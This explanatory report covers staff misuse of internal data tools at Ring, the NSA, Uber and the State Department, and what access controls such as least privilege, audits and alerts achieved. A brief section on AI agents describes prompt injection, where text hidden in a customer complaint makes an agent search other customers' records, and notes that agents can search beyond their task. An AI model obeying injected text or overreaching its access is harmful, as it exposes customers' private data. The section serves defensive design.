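# Staff misuse of internal data tools and its lessons for AI agent permissions

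## Internal data tools, the people who use them and the controls on their use

An internal data tool is software that lets an organisation's staff look up records about customers, patients, citizens or intelligence targets. Support desks, hospital wards, police forces and intelligence agencies all depend on such tools, and some of their staff have used them to look up partners, journalists or dissidents for reasons unrelated to their work. In response, organisations have developed a fairly standard set of controls. Many now give access to the same tools to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as databases, email and code. It is not yet clear how well controls designed for employees work on AI agents.

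An insider is a person or program with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. In this sense the word doesn't imply wrongdoing, but security specialists often use it more narrowly. One definition in *insider*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only those who use their access in ways that those who granted it did not approve.

Broad access usually starts from a practical need. A support worker cannot know which customer will call next. An engineer chasing a fault may have to see the real record that triggered it, and an analyst looking for a pattern often learns which records matter only after searching many of them. Opening everything is also less work than sorting out who needs what. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes small or immature organisations that let support staff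 see every customer record, either for efficiency or because nobody has built any controls.

In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection regulator, alleges that before September 2017 the home-camera company Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos. A support agent might have to view one customer's recordings to fix a problem, and an engineer working on the floodlight camera might need some outdoor video. But full access also let the support agent open the videos of thousands of customers who had never called, and let the engineer watch video from inside bedrooms.

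### The path of one look-up

When a customer of a payments company complains of a double charge, a support worker might open the customer database to check. The worker logs in, which establishes who they are (authentication), and the system then decides whether they may do what they are asking to do (authorisation). Barrett and colleagues treat these as separate steps. The difference matters because an insider has a valid login, so only the authorisation step can block misuse.

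That check compares the request with the worker's access scope, the set of records and actions that a user's permissions allow. The simplest version uses a list of names or groups. A more elaborate one also considers where the request comes from, or how many similar requests have arrived in the past hour. The scope is usually set by the principle of least privilege, which gives a user only the access the present task needs. Its opposite in practice is standing access, which stays in force whether or not a task needs it. Standing access tends to remain after the reason for it has ended. For example, state auditors told the Minnesota Legislature (2013) that some former employees could still get into a driver-records website that police use.

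Next, the tool may require users to record a reason for each search, called a per-query justification. A free-text box will accept almost anything. Barrett and colleagues prefer a structured reference, such as a customer case number, because software can then confirm that the record on the screen belongs to the customer who opened the case. They suggest tightening the rule in stages. At first, any open case is enough. Later, a case gives access only to that customer's record, and then only to the relevant parts of it, for a limited time and with the customer's approval.

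For more sensitive records, the organisation can require pre-approval, meaning a second person must consent before the search runs. This takes time, and an engineer may not feel able to refuse a request from a manager, or from a colleague standing at the desk. Barrett and colleagues see little value in the system if nobody can comfortably say no. They advise letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent check a share of all approvals.

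When the query runs, the worker sees the result and the system records in the access log who looked at what, and when. The entry's usefulness depends on the tool. A narrow tool that fetches one customer's payments leaves an exact entry. If an engineer instead opens a free-form session on the whole database, the log may show little more than the start of the session. A knowledgeable insider can bypass many of the systems meant to record the rest.

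An audit reviews logged searches to find improper ones. A teammate who acts as reviewer knows what normal work looks like and can spot a well-disguised search, but may also be a friend of the person who made it. A central team is more independent and can connect odd events across departments. Google uses both kinds of reviewer. Anomaly detection software flags searches that differ from an expected pattern, which helps reviewers decide where to look. If they find misuse, the person responsible may face a sanction, from a reprimand to dismissal or prosecution.

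Most systems also need a way to bypass these controls. An emergency override, which hospitals call "breaking the glass", immediately opens a normally closed record and logs the act for later review. Barrett and colleagues say that few people should have this power and that someone should monitor every use of it. They warn that unless reviews are regular and serious, overrides become routine and audits become a formality.

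### Prevention, detection and deterrence

These controls do different jobs, and some do more than one.

| Control | When it acts | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access scope | At the permission check | Prevents |
| Per-query justification | Before the search | Prevents if software verifies the reason; otherwise mostly deters |
| Pre-approval | Before the search | Prevents, and deters |
| Access log | As the search runs | Makes detection possible |
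| Anomaly detection | During or after the search | Detects |
| Audit | After the search | Detects |
| Sanction | After detection | Deters |

Preventive controls don't require anyone to work out what the user intends. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes an internal safeguard that limits what an employee can reach while acting alone. The limits apply whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or received the access by mistake. However, preventive controls also stop honest work when their designers misjudge what that work requires.

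Detection can cut months of spying down to days if somebody follows up on the alerts, but it comes too late for the person whose record someone has already read. The FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* alleges that Uber promised to monitor staff access closely after reports about its "God View" tracking tool, but neither designed nor staffed its system to watch thousands of workers. Even a well-staffed team would struggle to spot misuse, because staff make improper searches on the same screens as proper ones. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, recommends reviewing recent activity whenever someone with access to the most sensitive data leaves. Verizon credits this check with catching numerous breaches.

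Deterrence depends on users expecting to be caught. Ring's handbook and an agreement its employees signed both prohibited misuse of data, but no monitoring backed up these rules, and they had no visible effect on one employee. According to the FTC, he watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women between June and August 2017, picking out cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and often watching for an hour or more a day. A co-worker, rather than any technical control, caught him and told a supervisor, who at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed the report on only after noticing that the man was watching just "pretty girls". A permission check that required a support case or an engineering task for access would have blocked most of this viewing.

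### Four kinds of misuse

Why people misuse these tools matters, because a control that stops one kind can be nearly useless against another.

Curiosity and personal motives account for many of the best-known cases. An employee of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, targeted a number from her husband's phone because she suspected him of an affair (NSA, 2013). At Ring, an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her stored recordings. Such searches often leave a clue in the log, because the searcher and the subject share a surname, an address or an employer.

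An outsider without access to the data, such as a criminal or a foreign government, may pay an employee who has it. The victim may be a complete stranger to that employee, leaving no personal connection to point to the misuse. Outsiders can also use blackmail instead of money. Verizon cites data from almost 270,000 work computers, on which about one employee in 500 had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. Anyone who learned of it could blackmail that employee into handing over any records they can reach.

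An organisation can also order or tolerate misuse. Audits and approvals are weakest in these cases, because the person who reviews the search may be the person who wanted it. In MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016), Deb Roschen, a former county commissioner, says that authorities looked her up in law enforcement databases in retaliation for her questions about county spending and the sheriff's programmes. If she is right, only a reviewer outside the chain of command could have helped her.

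Careless searching involves no ill intent. An analyst runs a broad query where a narrow one would do, or tries out a new tool on a real person's name. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts complacent and unintentional acts as insider threats alongside malicious ones. The non-malicious acts may well be more common. Of the 766 breaches that Verizon's 2026 report attributes to misuse of privileges, convenience was the motive in 60%, money in 33%, espionage and grudges in 4% each, and fun in 2%. The typical convenience case is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Those figures cover only confirmed disclosures of data, so they are unlikely to include an employee who looks up a neighbour and tells nobody. Threats of punishment do little to prevent carelessness, because users do not think they are doing anything wrong, so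 narrowing their access works better.

### How an AI agent comes to hold the same access

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision. An agent takes in instructions, fetches further material, processes it and may then act, and it can repeat these steps several times before it answers. Given the complaint about the double charge, it might read the customer's message, look up the customer's record and payment history, issue a refund and write the reply. Each look-up can pass through the same permission check as the support worker's and leave the same kind of log entry.

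An AI agent can get its permissions in two ways. Under delegated access, it acts with the permissions of the person it works for, so if a support worker can open every customer's record, the worker's agent can too. It can also use a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. It is tempting to give a service account enough access for any task that might come up, and companies were doing this well before AI agents. The FTC alleges that until about September 2014, Uber let all its programs and engineers access one of its cloud data stores with a single shared key, which gave full control over everything in it.

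Both arrangements can make it unclear who is responsible for a search. With delegated access, the log may list searches under the name of a worker who never saw them. If the agent uses a shared service account, the log may not show which program or person was behind a search. Booth and colleagues therefore want to link an agent's actions to its own identity and to the human who authorised them. They leave open how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

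An AI agent doesn't have an employee's motives for misusing data, such as looking up an ex-partner or earning a bribe, but it can search far more widely than its task requires, and a person with bad motives can tell it what to search for. Outsiders can also misuse an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the text as an instruction. For example, a line hidden in a customer's complaint could make the agent search other customers' records. Much like bribing an employee, this gives an outsider the use of an insider's access, but the attacker doesn't have to find a willing accomplice.

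### What the known cases leave out

Published cases include only the misuse that somebody caught, so they cannot show how often misuse occurs. The FTC alleges that Ring "has no idea" how much improper viewing took place before February 2019, because until then it lacked basic measures to detect it. Every incident in the complaint came to light because someone happened to report it.

Minnesota's driver records offer rare evidence of the gap between confirmed misuse and questionable use. Investigations in fiscal year 2012 found that 88 law enforcement staff had misused the data, less than 1% of the roughly 11,000 users reported by MPR News. When the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor reviewed that year's logs, it found that over half of the users had searched for people who shared their name or surname, or had looked up one sex disproportionately often. Those searches could have been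 legitimate, since an officer named Johnson will come across other Johnsons in ordinary work, and the auditors told the Minnesota Legislature that they had not determined which of the questionable searches were work-related. The logs alone could not establish how many people beyond the 88 had misused the data.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Privilege misuse fell from nearly 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's study to just under 4% in 2026, and Verizon attributes part of the fall to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they can detect malicious insiders. An organisation that keeps good logs and reads them will have more cases to report than one that does neither. An organisation that reports many cases may therefore have working controls, and one that reports none may simply not have looked.

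## NSA analysts who spied on partners

The most detailed public account of misuse inside an intelligence agency is a five-page letter from 2013. In August that year, US officials told reporters that NSA officers had sometimes used the agency's surveillance systems to spy on love interests. Fox News' *NSA officers sometimes spy on love interests* reported that the practice was common enough to have its own label, LOVEINT, modelled on trade terms such as SIGINT (signals intelligence). John DeLong, the agency's chief compliance officer, said there had been "a couple" of wilful violations in the previous decade, but he did not have exact figures.

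In a request carried by the River Cities' Reader, Charles Grassley, then the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked how the NSA had discovered each case of misuse, what discipline followed and whether anyone had referred it for prosecution. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013), the agency's internal watchdog, replied on 11 September with 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since the start of 2003. It had two more investigations open and was reviewing a further allegation. In eight of the 12 cases, the people spied on included a current or former partner.

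### Searching stored data and ordering new collection

Some of the 12 employees ran queries, which search communications the agency already holds. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) stresses in a 2026 report that a query obtains no new communications. Other employees "tasked" a phone number, which makes the agency's systems start collecting the communications of whoever uses that number.

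An analyst who runs a query sees only what the agency already has, which for an ordinary person may be nothing. Tasking a phone number creates new recordings, which include whoever is on the other end of the line, and it continues until somebody stops it. In 2003, one employee tasked his foreign girlfriend's number for about a month to find out whether she was involved with local officials or in anything else that might get him into trouble.

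In the longest-running case, from about 1998 to 2003, a civilian employee working abroad put the phone numbers of nine foreign women under surveillance without a valid intelligence purpose and listened to their calls. For one number, he also used call chaining, which traces the other phones a number has been in contact with, and put those phones under surveillance too. Twice he collected the communications of a US person (a citizen, permanent resident or US organisation). A foreign woman who worked for the US government and was in a sexual relationship with him began to suspect that he was listening to her calls. She told another government employee, who reported it.

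In 2004, during a foreign posting, an NSA employee who suspected her husband of an affair targeted a number from his phone for surveillance. The system recorded his voice. She told NSA Security what she had done when she returned that year.

On his first day on the system in 2005, a serviceman at a site in the United States queried six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, who was a US person. He later testified that he had only wanted to practise, that the searches returned nothing and that he had read no US person's email. A review of the site's audit found the queries four days after he ran them.

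The table below follows the letter's numbering. The delay is the time between the first improper act and its discovery. The letter often gives only the year.

| Case | Date of act | Act | Means of discovery | Delay | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2004 | Civilian queried his home number and his girlfriend's | Confession before a polygraph | 7 years | Retired before discipline; prosecutors declined the case |
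| 2 | 2003 | Civilian tasked his girlfriend's number | Confession at a polygraph and interview | About 2 years | Retired before the investigation ended |
| 3 | 2004 | Civilian tasked a number from her husband's phone | Confession after a foreign posting | Same year | Resigned before dismissal |
| 4 | About 1998–2003 | Civilian tasked nine women's numbers | A woman's suspicion | About 5 years | Suspended without pay, then resigned |
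| 5 | 2001–2003 | Civilian targeted three foreign women | Unexplained | Unknown | Resigned before discipline |
| 6 | Not given | Civilian accessed two foreign nationals' communications | Polygraph | Unknown | Reprimand, 10 days' unpaid suspension, lost posting and promotion recommendation |
| 7 | 2011 | Civilian tasked her boyfriend's number and others | Confession during another investigation | Same year | Resigned before discipline |
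| 8 | 2005 | Serviceman queried a former girlfriend's email addresses | Audit | 4 days | Demotion, two months' half pay, restriction and extra duty |
| 9 | 2005–2006 | Civilian queried his girlfriend, another foreign national and his own name | Internal oversight office | Under 2 years | Resigned before dismissal |
| 10 | 2008 | Civilian searched for a target's relative in the US | Audit | Same year | Written reprimand |
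| 11 | 2009 | Serviceman queried his wife's communications | Audit | Same year | Demotion, two months' half pay, extra duty, lost access to classified information |
| 12 | 2009 | Service member queried a country's phone numbers to help learn its language | Audit | Same year | Lost database access and access to classified information |

### Discovery by audit and by confession

Audits found four of the 12 cases, and an oversight office within the NSA raised a fifth. Three came to light around polygraph tests, which employees may have to take when they renew a security clearance. Two employees confessed in other circumstances, and one woman's suspicion exposed the man who had targeted nine phone numbers. The letter does not explain how the remaining case was discovered. A 2013 Center for Public Integrity analysis attributed only two cases to audits or other internal checks, but the letter mentions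 an audit or a review of audit logs in four.

Audits that detected misuse did so fairly quickly. The only case with an exact interval took four days, and the other three came to light in the same year as the misuse. The timing of confessions varied much more. Two employees came forward within the year, but one man told nobody for seven years that he had searched for his girlfriend's number.

This comparison makes audits look somewhat better than they are. If an audit misses a search and the employee confesses years later, the letter classifies the case as a confession, so the delay does not count against audits. The man who waited seven years to confess had run an ordinary query of the kind that audits caught in other cases.

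All four cases that audits found involved queries. Audits found none of the four cases that the letter explicitly describes as tasking, or ordering collection. Three of those surfaced through confessions and one through the woman's suspicion. Auditors may have checked queries more closely than collection orders. Audits may also have improved over time, since every case they found dates from 2005 or later, while three of the four tasking cases began earlier. The fourth tasking case, from 2011, doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because the employee confessed that same year and an audit might have caught her later.

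In 2004, the man who waited seven years to confess tried to query his own home number and his girlfriend's. An automatic block stopped the first search because the number belonged to a US person, but the second went through because his girlfriend was a foreign national. The block enforced a rule about whose communications analysts could search and could not assess why he wanted them. The letter mentions no follow-up to the refused search, although an analyst looking up his own home number would have been an easy lead to check.

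Requiring written reasons might not have stopped him or his colleagues either. Several employees gave explanations that sounded almost professional. The woman who tasked her boyfriend's number said she routinely entered numbers she collected in social settings, to make sure she wasn't talking to "shady characters" and to help the agency's mission. The man who searched for his girlfriend and a language instructor said he was checking for security problems. Either could have typed the same explanation into a justification box, and a reviewer would have needed to know about the relationship to see through it.

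### Resignations, referrals and military punishments

Five of the nine civilians resigned and two retired before the agency could discipline them. Of the two who stayed, one received a written reprimand and the other lost ten days' pay, a planned posting and a promotion recommendation. These outcomes contradict what officials had told reporters a month earlier, that every LOVEINT violation had ended in administrative action or termination.

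All three service members faced consequences, perhaps because leaving was harder for them. Two went through a disciplinary procedure that let commanders demote them and halve their pay for two months without a criminal trial. The third lost access to the database and to classified information.

The letter records no prosecutions. It documents six referrals to the Justice Department, including some for conduct that investigators thought might have broken the criminal law on intercepting communications. It reports the result of only one referral, which prosecutors declined. In two other cases, the records were too poor to show whether anyone had made a referral. The letter mentions no referral in the remaining four. Techdirt's *DOJ Still Won't Admit If It Took Any Action Against NSA Analysts* reports that Grassley asked the Justice Department about the cases in October 2013 and later wrote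 again because he had received no answer.

The employees who resigned lost their NSA careers, which may have been a harsher penalty than the reprimand another employee received. But a quiet resignation does less to deter others, because colleagues may never learn the reason for it. Responsibility for discipline was also spread across several organisations. emptywheel's *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013), a post on a blog critical of US surveillance, points out that about half of the offenders appear to have worked for other agencies whose staff could use the NSA's systems.

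### Does a short list mean that the controls worked?

The NSA said in its defence that wilful violations were "very rare" and that it had "zero tolerance" for them. Twelve cases in more than ten years is a small number for an agency that handles so much private communication. But the Center for Public Integrity noted that such a low total could reflect either exceptionally well-disciplined staff or poor auditing.

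The confessions support the critics. Polygraph tests led to a quarter of the cases, but they would seldom turn up anything new if audits caught nearly all misuse. In the two of these cases that have dates, the misuse had gone undetected for two and seven years. An employee who never confessed, or who left before the next test, would not be on the list.

However, none of the polygraph cases involves misuse after 2006, which is some evidence that audits had improved and were catching it before polygraphs did. The evidence is weak because there are so few cases and because clearance renewals can be years apart, so misuse from 2010 might not have surfaced by 2013.

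The total also depends on what counts as intentional. DeLong said that the nearly 3,000 privacy violations in a single year that had just become public were unintentional. emptywheel replies that the NSA's own reports put about 9% of violations in a "due diligence" category, which covers analysts breaking rules they knew. At that rate, there would be well over 200 such violations a year. Few of these may have been personal, since an analyst might skip a required check to save time. The list of 12 is a better guide to confirmed spying for personal or otherwise improper purposes than to how often analysts disregarded the rules.

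Later disclosures have not produced a better count. In December 2014, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, the NSA released years of internal oversight reports and again gave the figure of 12 intentional cases. The Washington Times (2014) found that heavy redactions made the real number of violations difficult to determine. The reports describe one employee, possibly the woman in the letter, who searched her spouse's phone directory for numbers to target. Many entries concern simple mistakes, and The Intercept noted that analysts quite often targeted their own communications by accident.

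In the public-records request *LOVEINT*, Miller (2021) asked the NSA for yearly case figures since 2011 and details of any discipline that followed. The agency acknowledged the request, but Miller later had to follow up because no documents had arrived. The 2013 letter remains the only detailed list of cases.

### Later findings on the NSA's query controls

Most later evidence concerns data gathered under Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. The data also includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the privacy group EPIC says a court order keeps the programme running.

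NSA analysts need approval before they search this data for a US person. In principle, this is a much stronger control than an audit, but the agency did not reliably enforce it. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) describes an evaluation which found that analysts' searches for US persons did not always follow court-approved procedures or the agency's own policy. The NSA had not finished building a check that would warn analysts of a possible violation before a query ran, so it relied on analysts to remember the rules and on auditors to notice violations.

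The evaluation also found a gap in the automatic blocks. One query tool was meant to refuse terms on a "defeat list," but if a known US person's identifier was missing from the list, a search for it could still set off automated follow-on searches. The agency's records of search terms were also inconsistent, which made them harder to search. The Inspector General made 13 recommendations, and the NSA had dealt with seven before the report came out.

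The full evaluation became public after a lawsuit by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for changes to Section 702. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes two violations from a two-month sample of searches in early 2019. One analyst had run searches every day for several weeks before discovering, and reporting, that the agency's lawyers had not approved them. An auditor noticed that another analyst had searched outside the approved dates. Neither violation was necessarily deliberate, but discovery again depended partly on an analyst reporting their own violation.

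Personal searches continued after the 2021 evaluation. POGO cites congressional testimony about an analyst who looked up two people they had met through an online dating service, and two analysts who searched for a prospective tenant of a property they owned. Improper NSA queries rose by 7.7% in the second half of 2022 from the previous reporting period.

PCLOB's 2026 report is more favourable. It says that the NSA's query compliance has been consistently high since 2023, and that at least 99.82% of its targeting complied with the rules in each reporting period between June 2021 and November 2024. However, Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board had only one member at the time. Serious individual abuse can also occur despite a high compliance rate. The government targeted about 350,000 foreigners under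 Section 702 in 2025, so a 0.18% error rate could mean more than 600 incidents. Most would be delays and paperwork errors, and a handful of analysts spying on partners would not noticeably change the rate.

These figures may also leave out some searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants Congress to require warrants, cites press reports about a classified court opinion. According to those reports, the NSA is using "filtering" tools to look for Americans' communications without treating the searches as queries. If so, analysts could misuse the tools without the usual checks catching them. In late October, Laperruque complained in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) that the government had still not released the opinion.

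## Uber's God View

At the NSA, audits caught some improper searches within days. In November 2014, the ride-hailing company Uber promised its customers that it would monitor staff closely, but US regulators allege that it then hardly monitored them for months at a time.

### A live map of customers

God View was a live map of a city that showed the positions of Uber's cars and waiting customers. Two former employees told BuzzFeed News, in a story republished by ChinaTravelNews, that the tool was widely available to corporate staff. Drivers, who were contractors, had no access. The map also gave details of who was inside each car, according to Reveal's *Uber said it protects you from spying. Security sources say otherwise* (2016). A live map can help a local office see where cars are scarce, but that task doesn't require passengers' names.

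In early November 2014, BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan arrived at Uber's New York office for a meeting. Josh Mohrer, who ran the office, pointed at his phone and told her, "There you are. I was tracking you." He had also sent her logs of her past Uber trips, according to Engadget's *Uber looking into violations of its 'God View' customer-tracking app* (2014). She had not given permission for either. She was working on a story about the company at the time, according to *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations* (Gibson, 2014).

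BuzzFeed published its account on 18 November, a day after the press reported that another Uber executive, Emil Michael, had suggested hiring researchers to look into the private lives of journalists who criticised the company. Michael said he regretted the remark. Nothing in the reports shows that Mohrer was acting on the idea, but readers who had just learned of Michael's suggestion now knew that Uber's managers could track journalists.

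The tracking came to light because Mohrer told the person he was tracking, apparently without thinking he had anything to hide, and not through any technical control. An access log might not have helped much. When a map displays every customer at once, an employee can follow one of them without typing a name, and the log may record only that the employee opened the map. Fetching the person's past trips was different, because Mohrer would have had to look up her account.

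### The promise and the unread alerts

On the day the story appeared, Uber published a policy statement saying that staff could use customer data only for "a limited set of legitimate business purposes" and that specialists "closely monitored and audited" their access on an ongoing basis. In its complaint, revised in 2018, the FTC alleges that Uber did not keep this promise.

Uber had an automated monitoring system by December 2014, within about six weeks of the statement. According to the FTC, Uber neither designed nor staffed the system to monitor thousands of workers. Around August 2015, the company stopped using it and began to develop another. From then until May 2016, Uber did not follow up promptly on automated alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months, it monitored access only to the accounts of prominent insiders, such as its own executives. It checked access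 to anyone else's data only if an employee reported a colleague.

An alert is useful only if someone reads it, finds out why the employee made the search and acts on the answer. Uber could write the software once, but it needed people to review alerts for as long as staff had access. Reviewers would spend much of their time on false alarms, since nearly all searches are legitimate. An unreviewed alert may still serve as evidence months later, but in the meantime an employee who has looked up a former partner keeps the same access and can check again the next evening.

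Monitoring only prominent accounts misses the neighbours, colleagues and former partners whom staff have personal reasons to look up, even if it lets a small team focus on the famous people who attract more curiosity. A list of Uber's own executives would not have covered Bhuiyan, whose case had prompted the promise of monitoring.

### Former employees' accounts and Uber's reply

In a court declaration signed under penalty of perjury in October 2016, Ward Spangenberg, a former forensic investigator at Uber, said that weak security had let employees track politicians, celebrities and people they knew, including former partners and spouses. He told Reveal that employees had searched for Beyoncé's trips and helped men stalk their ex-girlfriends. Chapman (2016), in *Uber employees used app to ‘spy on ex-lovers, politicians and celebrities’*, reports that he worked at Uber from March 2015 to February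 2016. That period covers the last months of the first monitoring system and roughly the half-year when, according to the FTC, Uber monitored only insiders' accounts.

Four other former security staff, three of them anonymous, supported his account, though to reporters rather than under oath. Michael Sierchio, a senior security engineer who left in June 2016, said that employees could look up anyone's ride with "the flimsiest of justifications" and without approval. If so, a written reason was little more than a formality, because nobody checked it against the employee's work.

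Spangenberg described some controls. A pop-up message warned employees that Uber was monitoring them, but he said few took it seriously. Searches for customers labelled "MVPs" raised a flag, but this didn't protect other customers. An internal audit team also looked for unusual database activity and referred offenders for dismissal. Spangenberg, who helped with the team's investigations, thought a knowledgeable employee could avoid detection forever, because the data remained open and improper searches were hard to pick out from the "noise". His description of the team seems to conflict with the FTC's claim that for six months Uber checked most accounts only after a complaint. The team may have started its investigations from complaints in that period, or done its broader searches at other times.

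Spangenberg's account warrants some caution. He was suing Uber for age discrimination and whistleblower retaliation. Uber denied all his allegations and said it had fired him for breaking its code of conduct and wiping his laptop. He had also got into trouble for opening emails about his own performance review, which would be a small case of the misuse he was investigating, although he said he was only testing a search program. The FTC's findings support his claim that monitoring was weak, but they do not establish how many employees could see customers' trips.

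Uber's security chief, John Flynn, responded to the article in a memo to staff, which *Uber Security Head Warns Staff After Latest Tracking Controversy* (Roberts and Kokalitcheva, 2016) reproduces in full. Flynn wrote that much of the article's information was out of date and that it was "absolutely untrue" that all or nearly all employees had access to customer data. He said Uber now granted access to particular types of data according to an employee's role and purpose, sometimes only after managers and lawyers had approved it. He also said the company logged and routinely audited all access.

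Some staff needed these records. In a statement to Consumerist for *Security As An Afterthought* (2016), Uber gave the examples of anti-fraud staff investigating scams, a support worker crediting a refund and a safety team member looking into a traffic accident. But as at Ring, none of these jobs required standing access to every customer's records.

Flynn and the former employees may all have been right, because they were describing different periods. Flynn wrote his memo in December 2016, six months after Sierchio left and ten months after Spangenberg did. The FTC does not allege any lapse in monitoring after May 2016. But the memo on its own is weak evidence that the problem was over, since Uber had made a similar claim about auditing in 2014.

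Uber told Reveal that it had fired "fewer than 10" employees for improper access. One employee told Roberts and Kokalitcheva that a handful of people had lost their jobs earlier in 2016 for opening celebrities' trip data. If Uber mainly flagged searches for well-known people, it would mainly have caught the employees who made those searches, even if others were misusing the data too.

### One key to the whole data store

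Staff could also reach customers' trips without using God View. Uber kept database backups in an Amazon cloud service, and these included names, phone numbers, trip records and location data in readable text. According to the FTC, engineers and programs could all open this data store with one shared administrative key until about September 2014. An engineer could have used a backup to find out where someone had been, even if Uber had restricted God View.

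A shared key also makes misuse hard to trace. In early 2014, an Uber engineer posted the key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without realising the public could see it. That May, an outsider used it to open a file containing more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers. Uber learned of the leak only in September, after a tip from a former employee of a competitor. According to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement that ended the state's inquiry, Uber's investigators then found that someone had used the key from an internet address they could not readily link to authorised staff, and the key itself did not identify the user.

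Separate keys make access easier to trace, but they don't limit the damage if each key still grants too much access. In autumn 2016, intruders found another Uber key in a private GitHub repository and downloaded 16 files from the same data store. The files included about 25.6 million names and email addresses. Similarly, the damage someone can do with an AI agent's service account credentials depends on how broad the account's permissions are.

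### The New York and FTC settlements

Two days after BuzzFeed's story, the New York attorney general wrote to Uber about God View. A separate inquiry followed in February 2015, when Uber reported the theft of the drivers' data (Talk of the Sound, *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Settlement with Uber to Enhance Rider Privacy*, 2016). One agreement settled both inquiries in January 2016.

In the agreement, Uber said it had removed riders' personal information from the aerial view and limited staff access to that information. Of Uber's changes, taking the names off the map dealt most directly with what Mohrer had done, and it did not depend on anyone reading alerts. Uber also agreed to restrict location data to designated employees with a legitimate business purpose, and to enforce this with technical controls and a formal approval process.

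Removing names from one screen leaves them in the database behind it. Spangenberg and Sierchio told Reveal that thousands of employees could still search for live ride information after the settlement. Uber replied that it was complying.

The New York Attorney General also recorded Uber's statement that it had begun auditing employees' access to personal information. A lawyer for Uber signed the agreement on 28 December 2015, while, according to the FTC, the company was monitoring only prominent insiders' accounts. The statement may have been literally true, since Uber had run a broader system earlier that year, but it made the monitoring at the time sound much better than the FTC later described it. New York could cancel the agreement if any important statement by Uber proved inaccurate.

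The only violation in the attorney general's findings is Uber's late notice of the data breach, although press reports often described the $20,000 it paid in costs and penalties as a fine for God View. Uber discovered the breach on 17 September 2014 but did not notify the state and the affected drivers until 26 February 2015. The attorney general did not find that tracking Bhuiyan broke any law. Uber's largest payment was also over a data breach. In 2018, it agreed to pay $148 million to all 50 states and the District of Columbia for hiding the 2016 breach, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *AG Racine Reaches $148 Million Nationwide Settlement Over Uber Data Breach*. These penalties gave companies much more reason to report stolen data quickly than to stop their own staff from snooping.

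The FTC acted on the snooping indirectly, by charging that Uber had deceived customers when it promised monitoring that it did not carry out. A company that had made no such promise would not have faced the same charge. The FTC (2017) announced a first settlement in August 2017, then widened it after learning that Uber had concealed the second breach during the investigation. The final order of 2018 prohibits Uber from misrepresenting how it monitors staff access. It also requires Uber to run a comprehensive privacy programme and, for 20 years, to submit an independent assessment to the FTC every two years.

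An outside assessor who compared the date of each alert with the date someone investigated it would soon notice a nine-month backlog, but one who only confirmed that Uber had an alert system could miss it.

### Passport files and a list of 38 names

The US State Department had made a similar choice about whom to protect several years earlier. Its passport database held records on about 127 million people, and around 20,500 accounts could search it. The department flagged the files of certain well-known people. When someone opened one, staff received an alert and checked whether the user had a proper reason. Officials said at a press briefing that the list had 38 names and that two people did the checking (*State Depart's Report on Passport Records Access*, State Department transcript, 2008).

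The list worked for the people on it: its alerts revealed that workers had opened the files of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and John McCain, who were all running for president. Other people had no such protection. At the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Passport Files* (2008), Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether an employee looking up a neighbour or a former girlfriend would trigger any alert, and the department's acting inspector general confirmed that it would not. The system could show that someone had opened a file, but not whether they had been entitled to.

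To see how far the problem might extend, the inspector general's office chose 150 prominent people and counted how often users had accessed their files between September 2002 and March 2008. Users had accessed 127 of the files, or 85%, a total of 4,148 times. One person's file was accessed 356 times by 77 users. Strickler reports in *More Passport Files Breached* that Beyoncé's file was among the most frequently opened.

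These figures do not measure misuse. In *Testimony of Mark Duda*, Duda (2008) told the senators that his office had not determined which hits were authorised, and that the department had no standard for judging whether 85% was unusually high. A single visit could also easily produce four hits, because finding a record counted as one, opening it added at least two and printing it added another. It is harder to explain why 77 separate users would need the same passport file.

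After the scandal, the department raised the number of staff checking alerts from two to eight and began random audits. It also closed the accounts that nobody had used for 90 days, which were almost half the total. This left fewer logins to steal or misuse, but did not stop anyone who was already snooping regularly. The list of flagged names grew to more than 1,000, still fewer than one in 100,000 passport holders. The random audits were the more important change for ordinary people, because they could detect a search for anyone, flagged or not.

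Punishment had been uneven. The inspector general's report found that supervisors decided on discipline case by case, without guidance. It recommended a standard table of penalties. According to The Washington Times (2008), consular officials rejected the idea and said their existing policies were sufficient. By July 2008, five contract workers had lost their jobs.

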